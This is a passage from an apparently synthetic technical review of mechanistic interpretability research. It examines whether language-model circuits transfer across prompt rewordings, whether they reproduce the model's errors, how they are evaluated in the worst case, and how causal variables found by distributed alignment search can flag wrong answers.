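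Transfer can fail abruptly in entity binding. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes, as in "The fan is in box E, the computer is in box H, …", and end with "Box E contains the". Asking about a different box changes the relevant fact's position in the list, much as reordering the list would. The table gives faithfulness in Qwen.

| Place of the relevant fact | Circuit from place 1 | Circuit from place 8 | Circuit from the same place |
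|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The circuit from place 1 works reasonably well on the first seven places but performs far worse on the eighth. Testing it only on places 2 to 7 would have given little warning of this drop. The circuit from place 8 works on all eight places.

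In Llama, the circuits for places 1 and 8 fail on each other's prompts. This may not have been predictable from what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found about such lists. In their experiments, the positional mechanism was precise at both ends of a list and vague in the middle, which would suggest that the first and last places have the most in common. The two findings may still be compatible, since pointing precisely to the start of a list could require different edges from pointing precisely to the end.

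The criterion for transfer is not ideal for judging predictions, because it penalizes a borrowed circuit only for scoring lower than the native one. In Qwen, the circuit from eight-item lists has a faithfulness of 1.98 on two-item lists, where the native circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a success, although the borrowed circuit's preference for the right answer is about twice the model's. Conversely, the circuit from place 8 counts as a failure on place 3 because it scores 0.96 and the native circuit scores 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to 1, a perfect match. Places 3 and 8 are one of the seven pairs that fail in both directions, and a criterion based on distance from 1 would have moved them to the one-way group.

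The noise floor also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. If Rai and colleagues had searched for each circuit again on new discovery prompts, the faithfulness scores would have varied more, so some of the 86 one-way results may be due to chance.

Circuits transferred between simple rewordings better than the overall figures suggest. Llama's circuits for three phrasings of an addition question, such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?", each had a faithfulness between 0.96 and 1.03 on all three phrasings. In IOI, Llama's circuits for the two name orders and for passive sentences had a faithfulness between 0.85 and 1.02 on one another's prompts. The seven two-way failures all involve more than a simple change of phrasing. Three come from replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y", one in each model. Another three come from changing the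 position of a fact in a list. The last is between Llama's circuits for IOI sentences with three people and for sentences that mention the recipient twice.

Wang and colleagues designed prompts to make GPT-2 small fail by mentioning the recipient twice. Rai and colleagues tested the same kind of prompt, mentioning that Mary was on the phone at the store before introducing John and the drink. GPT-2 small answered 68.4% of these correctly, compared with about 99% of ordinary IOI prompts. Qwen scored 99.8% and Llama 100%. The weakness that Wang and colleagues derived from the circuit therefore appears in GPT-2 small but not in these two larger models.

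These prompts also provide some evidence for S2 hacking, Nainani and colleagues' explanation of why a circuit outperformed the model. Rai and colleagues' ordinary IOI circuit did not outperform the model on the prompts with a second "Mary", where its faithfulness was only 0.61. Their ablation changes the second "John" but keeps both mentions of "Mary", whereas Wang and colleagues' averages removed the repetition of "Mary". If S2 hacking is the right explanation, changing the ablation in this way should stop the circuit from outperforming the model. The circuits and faithfulness formulas also differ, however, so this is not a clean test.

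### How one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms

Most published circuits come from a dataset that mixes several templates. If the model handled two of those templates in different ways, would the faithfulness score reveal it? Rai and colleagues tested an extreme case by mixing prompts from two different tasks and searching for a single circuit. These are the results for IOI and sequence completion in GPT-2 small:

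| Discovery prompts | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| IOI only | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion only | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The sequence circuit does worse on IOI than ablating everything would. But the mixed circuit, which has the same number of edges, does as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. It shares about 39% of its edges with only the IOI circuit, 32% with only the sequence circuit, and 27% with both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score of 0.63 could not tell that it combines two mechanisms.

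This can happen because EAP-IG averages an edge's scores over all the prompts. An edge that matters for half of them keeps about half its score, which may still place it among the top 5%. In GPT-2 small, the top 5% is about 1,600 edges, enough to include the most important parts of both circuits. Even when IOI prompts made up only 30% of the data, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's faithfulness.

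With EAP-IG, the result was similar for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and no mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. With the cruder EAP, it appeared in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so it essentially worked on only one task. Rai and colleagues therefore say that the effect can happen, not that it always does.

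Mixing two wordings differs from mixing two tasks, but it would cause the same problem for forecasting. A mixed circuit would reproduce the model's answers on both wordings. A researcher who interpreted it as one algorithm could give a wrong forecast for a third wording that activates only half of it. This is a version of the earlier example in which a position circuit and a repetition circuit agree on every discovery prompt.

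To separate such mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose computing edge scores for every prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction, the groups mostly matched the variants. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups.

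The circuits from these groups gave less clear results. In four of the seven pairs, each circuit worked on one variant but not the other, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than grouping at random, which suggests that many one-way failures do not reflect separate mechanisms.

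The sorting also requires edge scores for each prompt, which means running the model on it. Rai and colleagues leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group. Forecasting would require assigning it from its text alone.

### A circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a separate circuit for each of 3,000 IOI prompts in three models. Its method, ACC++, starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and identifies what makes each one attend where it does. A head attends from one token to another because of what earlier components wrote at those two tokens. ACC++ splits that content into pieces, each of which is one component's output along one direction that the head's query and key matrices respond to. It removes the most influential pieces one by one until the head's attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces, called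 signals, become the circuit's edges. ACC++ then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt, so it can detect components that respond to the sentence frame, which patching misses. This makes it well suited to comparing templates. Its circuits are also small, averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges for IOI in GPT-2 small.

The circuits formed groups, but what separated the groups depended on the model:

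- In GPT-2 small, as mentioned earlier, they split by name order.
- In Pythia-160M, they split by finer details of wording, such as "working at the store" versus "commuting to the store".
- In Gemma-2 2B, neither order nor wording separated them cleanly.

A list of risky prompt changes made for one model may be wrong for another, even when both perform the same task almost perfectly.

In GPT-2 small, the order of the giver and recipient changes how the circuit finds the name to copy. When the giver comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and name-mover head 9.9 uses this mark to find the right name. When the recipient comes first, the right name is no longer the second item, and the circuit relies on more general cues about parallel structure. Head 9.9 copies the right name in both cases, but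 the signals that steer it have a negative cosine similarity, meaning that they point in directions more than 90 degrees apart.

The transfer results fit this account. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues' circuit from recipient-first prompts had a faithfulness of only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those prompts. The giver-first circuit transferred better, scoring 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, where the recipient-first circuit scored 0.59. A search on recipient-first prompts alone could easily miss the heads that mark the second item in a pair, because the model does not need them there. ACDC-style ablation of individual edges also showed worse transfer from recipient-first to giver-first prompts than the reverse, so the difference is probably not an artefact of EAP-IG's approximation.

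The three-step algorithm ignores name order, so this description could produce a new forecast. If the model depends on the mark for the second item in a pair, its preference for "Kelly" should fall when the names no longer form a pair, as in "Jack went to the garden, where Kelly was waiting. Jack gave a basketball to". It should fall less after the same edit to a recipient-first prompt, where the model relies on other cues. A failed forecast would also be informative, because the descriptions of the signals are uncertain. A language model wrote them from texts that strongly activate each signal. In a test of whether a description fitted those texts better than random ones, 63% of signals passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma.

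Circuits that fall into separate groups may still share a mechanism. In Pythia, the researchers compared a typical "working at" circuit with a typical "commuting to" circuit and found that most strongly matching signals belonged to the same heads, with only the names and objects swapped. The groups also became more distinct as the comparison became more detailed. A model can use the same heads for two prompts but send different signals between those heads, so whether the prompts share a circuit depends partly on what the researcher counts as a part of the circuit. When the researchers translated IOI into other languages, the models likewise reused many components, but often with signals specific to one language.

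Wu and colleagues found a sharper division between circuits for subject–verb agreement. They used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, with enough edges to bring the average faithfulness error below 0.2. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits sharing many edges within a group and almost none across groups. Circuits also varied by template in IOI and the year-comparison task, and in Pythia-160M.

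Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express the task in countless templates and each new one might engage different parts of the model. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict how intervening on a known circuit will affect the model's behaviour on an unfamiliar template. In one example, they took a circuit that should favour plural verbs from one prompt and patched it into another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

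The first conclusion goes further than the evidence. Subject–verb agreement had several templates but only two groups of circuits. If most new templates fall into groups already studied, a handful of circuits could cover nearly all of them. To support the pessimistic conclusion, researchers would have to show that the number of groups keeps growing as they add templates. Wu and colleagues do recognize that the field lacks a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit.

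Wu and colleagues also tested weight sparsity as a possible remedy. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, which made the bracket forecasts possible, have smaller circuits than ordinary models, perhaps partly because sparsity forces a model to use one circuit for all templates. On two coding tasks, choosing between single and double quotation marks and between "else" and "elif", sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose substantially as the models became sparser, but so did overlap between the two tasks, which became about as high as the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. Both may have risen simply because a model with few connections has to reuse them for everything.

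### Sampling noise and real differences

One set of results, from Méloux and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. They reported an average edge overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased prompts, but only 0.56 between circuits from resamples of the original prompts. Taken at face value, these figures mean that rewording every prompt changes the circuit less than resampling the prompts does. Wu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits, but an average overlap of 0.80 hardly supports that claim.

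The absence of subject–verb prompts from the paraphrasing test does not explain the gap. The detailed results from Méloux and colleagues allow a comparison restricted to the five combinations of model and task that all the tests share:

| Change to the discovery prompts | Overlap, all combinations | Overlap, shared five | Disagreement with the model, shared five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 | 38% |
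| Generate new prompts | 0.79 | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrase the prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15% |

The gap between resampling and paraphrasing grows from 0.24 to 0.37. The subject–verb task had raised the average for resampling, partly because its circuit in GPT-2 small had only one edge and was therefore identical every time.

The more likely explanation is that the tests used different prompts. Méloux and colleagues had both a fixed set of prompts from Hanna and colleagues and programs that generate new ones. Resampling a dataset should roughly imitate drawing a fresh one, so the first two rows of the table should be similar, but they differ greatly. On IOI, the circuits from the original dataset disagreed with the two Llama models on 65% and 69% of prompts before resampling, and on 66% and 69% after it. The figures were only 15% and 22% on newly generated prompts, and 16% and 18% on paraphrased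 prompts. Resampling therefore did not cause the high error, and the paraphrased prompts behave like the generated ones.

If so, the fair comparison is between paraphrased prompts, where circuit overlap was 0.80, and newly generated prompts, where it was 0.75. Paraphrasing changed these circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. That is still encouraging for rewording, though less surprising than it seemed in the original comparison.

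It must also be reconciled with the near-zero overlap between template groups. Méloux and colleagues found one circuit for a whole dataset, while Wu and colleagues found one for each prompt. This difference matters. For example, suppose prompts from template A use edges 1 and 3, and prompts from template B use edges 2 and 3.

| Comparison | First circuit | Second circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
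| One prompt from A, one from B | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.33 |
| Two datasets, each half A and half B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |

The model processes A and B differently in both rows, but averaging over a dataset hides the difference, as it did in Rai and colleagues' mixing experiment. If paraphrasing leaves the mix of templates in a dataset roughly unchanged, the pooled circuit can stay the same even though the model has switched mechanisms on individual prompts.

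Circuit size also affects overlap. Méloux and colleagues added edges from the highest-ranked down, stopping once a path connected the input to the output, which gave about 7 edges for IOI in the Llama models and 20 in GPT-2 small. Replacing just two of seven edges lowers the overlap to 5/9, or 0.56. An overlap figure therefore needs a baseline from circuits of the same size, found in the same way.

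As a baseline, Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.58 between two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts, compared with 0.026 for two random sets of edges. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions had overlaps between 0.30 and 0.48. These are lower than sampling noise alone produces, but noise still accounts for most of their distance from 1. In IOI, the average overlap between name orders and voices was between 0.53 and 0.60, about the same as between two halves of one variant. The baseline for full datasets is probably somewhat higher than 0.58, because splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for each search and makes the circuits noisier.

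Better scoring can reduce the noise. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. They also proved that in the simple case where several components add separate contributions to the output, CEAP ranks the components correctly, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

For example, let the input *x* move from 0 (the corrupted prompt) to 1 (the clean one). Component A has activity x³ and adds the square of its activity to the output. Component B has activity x and adds 0.8 times its activity. Removing A lowers the output by 1.0 and removing B lowers it by 0.8, so A matters more. EAP-IG multiplies each component's total change in activity, which is 1 for both, by the average gradient along the way. This average is 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so EAP-IG ranks B higher. CEAP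 weights each step's gradient by the change in activity during that step. If the steps are small enough, this gives 1.0 for A and 0.8 for B, so CEAP ranks A higher.

Faithfulness scores can also be noisy when a circuit is checked on single prompts. On one subject–verb prompt, Wu and colleagues' circuit had a faithfulness error of only 0.27 with 31 edges, but adding more edges raised it to about 80. They trace such extreme values to the denominator of the faithfulness formula. Suppose that going from the corrupted to the clean prompt shifts the full model's preference by 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.50. Faithfulness, the circuit's shift divided by the full model's, is then 0.83, and the gap between the shifts is 0.10. If the shifts on another prompt are 0.01 and 0.06, faithfulness is 6, which looks much worse even though the gap is only 0.05.

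Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless, which is probably right for judging a circuit's overall quality. It matters more for predicting prompt sensitivity, because a gap of 0.05 may reverse the answer when the model barely prefers one verb to the other. On such prompts, Wu and colleagues found that the total effect is spread more evenly over many edges, so a circuit of a given size captures a smaller share of it. This supports the earlier concern that circuits are least complete when the model barely prefers one answer. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks.

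### Different circuits, same answers

The results so far concern what happens inside the model. Whether its answers change is a separate matter. Rai and colleagues also report accuracy on many variants, and in GPT-2 small it bears little relation to whether the circuits transfer:

| Change to the prompt | Circuits transfer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IOI: recipient first → giver first | One way only | 98.8% → 99.6% |
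| IOI: names → "Person X" and "Person Y" | Neither way | about 99% → 99.8% |
| Sequence completion: shorter match → longer match | Both ways | 100% → 65.0% |

In the sequence task with the longer match, the prompt contains two nearly identical lists with different endings, and the model has to use the name three places before the missing one to tell which list it is continuing. It often fails, even though the circuits for the shorter and longer matches work equally well on each other's prompts. The model apparently uses much the same parts on both but does worse on the harder one. Comparing the two circuits would not have revealed this difference in accuracy. In IOI, comparing the circuits for the two name orders would have led a researcher to expect a difference in accuracy that does not exist.

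Running the circuit is more informative here than comparing edges. The circuit from the shorter match had a faithfulness of 0.89 on the longer match, so on average it favored the right name about as strongly as the full model did on these harder prompts. Running it might therefore have shown that the model would do poorly on them. But an average doesn't show which prompts the model will get wrong, and two circuits can have the same average while failing on different prompts.

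Edge overlap does not reliably show whether one circuit can replace another. In Llama, the circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:" overlap by only 0.35, but each has a faithfulness of at least 0.90 on the other's prompts. In Qwen, the circuits for places 3 and 8 in a list overlap more, at 0.46, but the circuit for place 3 has a faithfulness of only 0.39 on place 8. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits overlapped even less than the Llama pair but gave the same answers.

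The choice of tasks also limits what we can learn from these studies about prompt sensitivity. Faithfulness is hard to interpret when a model cannot do the task, so Rai and colleagues left out combinations of model and task with low accuracy. One of these was addition in Qwen, where accuracy was 19.6%, 85.0% and 17.2% for three phrasings of the question. Part of this variation may be an artefact of scoring, because Qwen splits numbers into several tokens and the test checked only one. Even so, this is by far the largest effect of phrasing in their data, and the circuit comparison does not cover it. Llama was right on 100% of prompts in every IOI variant, so there were no changes of answer for a circuit to predict.

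To predict responses from groups of circuits, a researcher would need to know which group a new wording belongs to and what answer that group's circuit will produce. For GPT-2 small, the researcher can identify the group by reading the order of the names in the prompt. Name order helps little in predicting the answer, though, because the model is correct about 99% of the time on ordinary IOI prompts in either order.

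## Whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes

If a circuit matches only the model's successes, it will keep giving the right answer after a rewording that makes the model answer wrongly, and a researcher who runs the circuit will forecast no change. GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on ordinary IOI prompts, but a large enough sample contains hundreds, so researchers can check whether its circuits make the same mistakes.

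In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues divided prompts into those the full model got right and those it got wrong, then measured how often a circuit chose the model's answer in each group. *Error agreement* is how often the circuit chose the same wrong answer as the model on the prompts the model got wrong. They tested IOI, six combinations of model and task from the MIB benchmark, and a docstring task in which a four-layer model names the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

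On IOI, only the scores of the two names were compared, so an error means that GPT-2 small gave the repeated name the higher score. This happened on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table shows the results under mean ablation, which replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average.

| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
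| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Edge Pruning uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. EAP-IG's circuit matches the most errors, but it contains about a fifth of the model's edges. All three automated searches were designed to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts where the model was wrong. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The low error agreement therefore does not come from explicitly rewarding right answers during the search.

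### How a high average hides the errors

Errors are so rare on this task that they barely affect an overall score. Applying the percentages for Wang and colleagues' circuit to all 100,000 prompts gives:

| | Right answers matched | Errors matched | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 98,620 of 99,116 | 134 of 884 | 98.8% |
| Always giving the right name | 99,116 of 99,116 | 0 of 884 | 99.1% |

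A rule that always outputs the correct name matches the model's output more often than the circuit does, but it can never predict the model's mistakes.

Average logit differences have the same problem. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3.5 on 991 prompts and −0.5 on the other nine, for an average of 3.464. A circuit that scores 3.5 on the same 991 prompts and +1.0 on the nine has an average of 3.478. The circuit reproduces none of the model's nine errors, but its average is within half a percent of the model's.

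Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the model, right or wrong, on 99% of held-out prompts. They used 100 test prompts, on which the model would make about one error at its usual rate. A circuit that never reproduced the model's errors could easily get the same score.

### Close decisions

Low error agreement may have a less damaging explanation. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change which one scores higher. The circuit might therefore often differ from the model on close decisions in general, whether or not the model gets them right.

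To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that was about equally close. The gap between the model's two highest-scoring answers had to be the same to within 0.1 logits. These are some of the results, the first three under mean ablation:

| Setting | All right answers matched | Equally close right answers matched | Errors matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Wang and colleagues' circuit | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
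| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions, 2% of edges | 80.0% | 46.7% | 54.9% |

For Llama, closeness explains the whole gap, because the circuit matches close right answers even less often than it matches errors. The docstring circuit matched errors slightly better than right answers even before the pairing, but this exception depends on the ablation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the parts of the model outside the circuit with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's, the same circuit matched 89.9% of right answers and 60.0% of errors.

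Gemma 2 2B falls in between. On the easier science questions, some of its circuits still matched errors 15 to 21 percentage points less often after the pairing. Yet this setting scored 0.039 on *MIB*'s distance measure, which averages over prompts and equals 0 for a perfect match.

On IOI, a large gap remains after the model's errors are paired with equally close right answers. Wang and colleagues' circuit chooses the wrong name on 14.8% of the errors and 5.1% of the right answers. Its choice of name predicts the model's errors with an AUC-ROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. EAP-IG's circuit gets 0.62. The size of a circuit's logit difference might predict errors better than its choice of name alone.

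Rewording a prompt is most likely to flip the model's answer when the model only weakly prefers that answer. A circuit that matches about half of these close answers is a poor guide to flips, even if it reproduces right and wrong answers equally well. Wu and colleagues recommend that faithfulness scores be more lenient on such prompts. This makes sense for judging a circuit as a whole, but a score meant to predict flips should give them more weight.

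### Attempts to raise error agreement

A search can fail to find the missing parts even when the model gets many of the discovery prompts wrong. On the hard science questions, Gemma got 38.4% of those prompts wrong, but a circuit with 1% of its edges matched 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its errors.

Zhang and colleagues also gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on the model's errors, but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its right answers. Per 100,000 ordinary prompts, the circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. A search on 500 errors and 500 right answers gave a similar result.

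Adjusting the output worked better in one case, Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the hard science questions. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed correction to the circuit's score for each answer letter, which raised agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% on errors and from 59.3% to 70.3% on right answers. Much of the mismatch apparently came from a bias towards certain letters. The correction could make forecasts more accurate, but it does not explain why the model itself prefers certain letters.

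The score used to choose between circuits can also favor the wrong one. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits on IOI and three other tasks, using four discovery methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit whose output distribution was closer to the model's on one set of prompts matched fewer of the model's answers on another set. They attribute this partly to ablation, which gives the remaining components unfamiliar inputs, as in S2 hacking. They selected 100 such pairs for a follow-up, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96 of them.

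### Adding heads to the IOI circuit

Zhang and colleagues had more success when they added parts directly to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one position in the prompt. Their search rewarded agreement with the model's errors, and penalised extra parts and any substantial loss of agreement on right answers. They ended up with 63 additions.

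They then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 held-out prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. It matched 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit, and 98.9% of its right answers, down from 99.3%. Overall agreement barely changed, because the larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell more, by 0.85 percentage points.

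Two controls suggest that the choice of heads matters. Random additions with the same structure reached a median error agreement of 29.3%, so enlarging the circuit accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, by enough to lose about as many right answers, reached only 20.4%. Error agreement also rose, though by less, from 40.9% to 60.9%, when Zhang and colleagues replaced omitted activity with activity from another prompt instead of an average.

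One of the recovered errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney". According to Zhang and colleagues' analysis, this happens as follows:

1. Some of the added heads attend to the object, "bone", and pass on information about it.
2. This information changes how the S-inhibition heads read the second "Courtney". These heads normally turn the name-mover heads away from the repeated name.
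3. The altered signal makes the name-mover heads attend more to "Courtney".
4. The name-mover heads copy "Courtney" into the output.

The original circuit already included the heads in steps 2 to 4 but lacked the input from the object. When Zhang and colleagues patched only the altered S-inhibition signal into it, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 recovered errors. They also replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from a version of the prompt containing "snack", which restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated this replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

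Other errors involve how the model represents the correct name. In one prompt where the model answers "Vanessa" instead of "Katie", five heads in the first layer change how later heads find "Katie". The name-mover heads then retrieve "Katie" less, and the negative name movers, which make the model less likely to output the name they attend to, retrieve it more. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

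*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on closing one to four brackets in a line of Python. It found that many components each promote an answer independently, and that errors occur when unreliable components outweigh reliable ones. In CodeLlama 7B, one attention head favoured the right token almost every time, while the full model's accuracy averaged 96%. Strengthening the reliable components raised some models' accuracy from 0% to about 100%. A circuit made only of the reliable components would therefore do the task well but fail to show when the model gets it wrong.

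### Worst-case inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked beyond averages and searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from their models. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's for all one million pairs. The corrupted prompts supplied the activations for the ablated parts.

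For IOI, the average divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Several of the worst prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace. After "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the model's top answer was "Erica", but the circuit's was "them" with most of the worst corrupted prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. However, "basketball" appears in the ten worst pairs as often as "kiss", and half of those pairs share one corrupted prompt, so the activity substituted from the corrupted prompt may cause part of the difference.

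They also ran a milder test in which the corrupted prompt kept the same place and object. The average divergence fell to 0.59, but the maximum was still 8.83. In all ten of the worst pairs, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the repeated one. This is the reverse of the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues measured, and predictions based on the circuit would include mistakes that the model does not make. All ten prompts also say that two people "had a lot of fun at" a place, rather than "went to" it. The circuit may therefore be less reliable with that wording, though ten extreme cases cannot show how often it fails.

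The circuit for comparing years did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst pairs of the harsher test. A circuit can therefore be free of rare, severe mismatches, at least on a task this simple.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. With about 1,050 random prompts, a researcher can set an upper limit on the divergence and be 95% confident that at least 99% of prompts stay below it. The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so it gives no assurance about a new wording.

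Later work aims for guarantees over whole regions of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as input-robust if

‖circuit(z) − model(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input *z* within a chosen distance of a set of examples, where *δ* is the largest difference allowed. To apply this to wording, one has to express similar wordings as a region of numbers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do so by enclosing the numerical representations of each word's synonyms. Their verification methods do not yet scale to a full language model, so they test simplified stand-ins for its layers, one layer at a time. Because each word keeps its place, the regions also do not cover reordering.

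### From ordinary errors to rewordings

Zhang and colleagues studied errors on ordinary prompts, so applying their results to reworded prompts is an inference. This inference is plausible because the recovered errors often depend on the object, which the three-step algorithm does not use. Under that algorithm, changing "bone" to "snack" should never affect which name the model rates more likely. The larger circuit suggests that this change sometimes matters, and one could test this by changing the word in the prompt and running the full model.

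Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, come closest to such a test. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts, each with one of eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Across five sets of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%. But they counted any word other than the right name as a failure and did not report what the model wrote instead. "The" is a natural next word after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house", so the model may still have ranked the right name above the wrong one. They also did not run a circuit on these prompts.

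Rewordings could also cause errors through parts that the circuit already contains. For example, a second "Mary" makes GPT-2 small err more often, as Wang and colleagues predicted from the heads in the published circuit. Error agreement might then be higher on reworded prompts than on ordinary ones, if the ablation leaves the relevant signals in place. Researchers could test this by collecting rewordings that flip the model's answer, pairing them with others equally close to the original prompt that do not, and measuring how often the circuit's answer flips too. There should be enough flips to study, since Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases. However, their sentences were not IOI prompts, and a changed prediction is not always a mistake.

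## Scores from internal variables that flag wrong answers on reworded prompts

Running a circuit by itself is a poor way to find a model's mistakes, partly because ablating the rest of the model can remove the activity that caused them. Huang and colleagues instead keep the whole model, find where it holds an important intermediate result, and check on each new prompt whether that result still works as it should. If it doesn't, the answer is probably wrong. On reworded and otherwise altered prompts, this check usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence does. This is the strongest evidence that knowing a mechanism helps predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, but the check detects errors rather than forecasting them, since the model has to process the new prompt first.

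### Finding where the model keeps an intermediate result

The method starts from an algorithm the model may be following. For IOI, the model could work out whether the name that occurs only once came first or second in the sentence, then output the name in that position. This position is a *causal variable*, an intermediate value that determines the answer. It resembles the position signal that the S-inhibition heads pass on in GPT-2 small, but the main model here is Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

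The model may spread this variable over many of the numbers in the residual stream. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a limited set of directions in the stream that hold it:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly, a base and a source, and record the residual stream of each at a chosen layer and token.
2. In the base run, replace the part of the stream that lies along the candidate directions with the same part from the source run.
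3. Let the model finish, and compare its answer with the one the algorithm implies.
4. Adjust the directions to make the implied answer more likely, and repeat with other pairs.

The replacement in step 2 is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

The rows of *Q* are the candidate directions. QᵀQ picks out the part of a stream that lies along them, and I − QᵀQ keeps the rest.

Suppose that in the base prompt, John and Mary were working at the store and John decided to give a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the second name. In the source prompt, Kelly and Jack were working at the garden and Jack gave something away, so the right answer is "Kelly", the first name. If the patch carries over only the answer's position, "first", the model should answer "John". That name is wrong for the base prompt and absent from the source prompt, so the model cannot pass the test by copying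 either prompt's right answer.

Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 such pairs. For IOI they used 256 directions in layers 9 to 12, at the last token of the repeated name's second occurrence. These directions show where the model stores the result of one step but not which heads compute it, so they are less than a circuit. Huang and colleagues took the algorithms from earlier research.

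### Checking the result on a new prompt

*Counterfactual simulation* applies these directions to a prompt of an unfamiliar kind. The ordinary IOI prompts in this study tell the model to output the name that is not repeated. The reworded ones present the sentence as a story and ask which character is likely to end up with the object. Suppose the model reads the story about Kelly and Jack in this form and answers "Kelly":

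1. Record the position variable at the second "Jack".
2. Take an ordinary prompt that the model is known to answer correctly, such as the one about John and Mary.
3. Insert the recorded variable into it. Kelly came first in the story, so the model should now answer "John".
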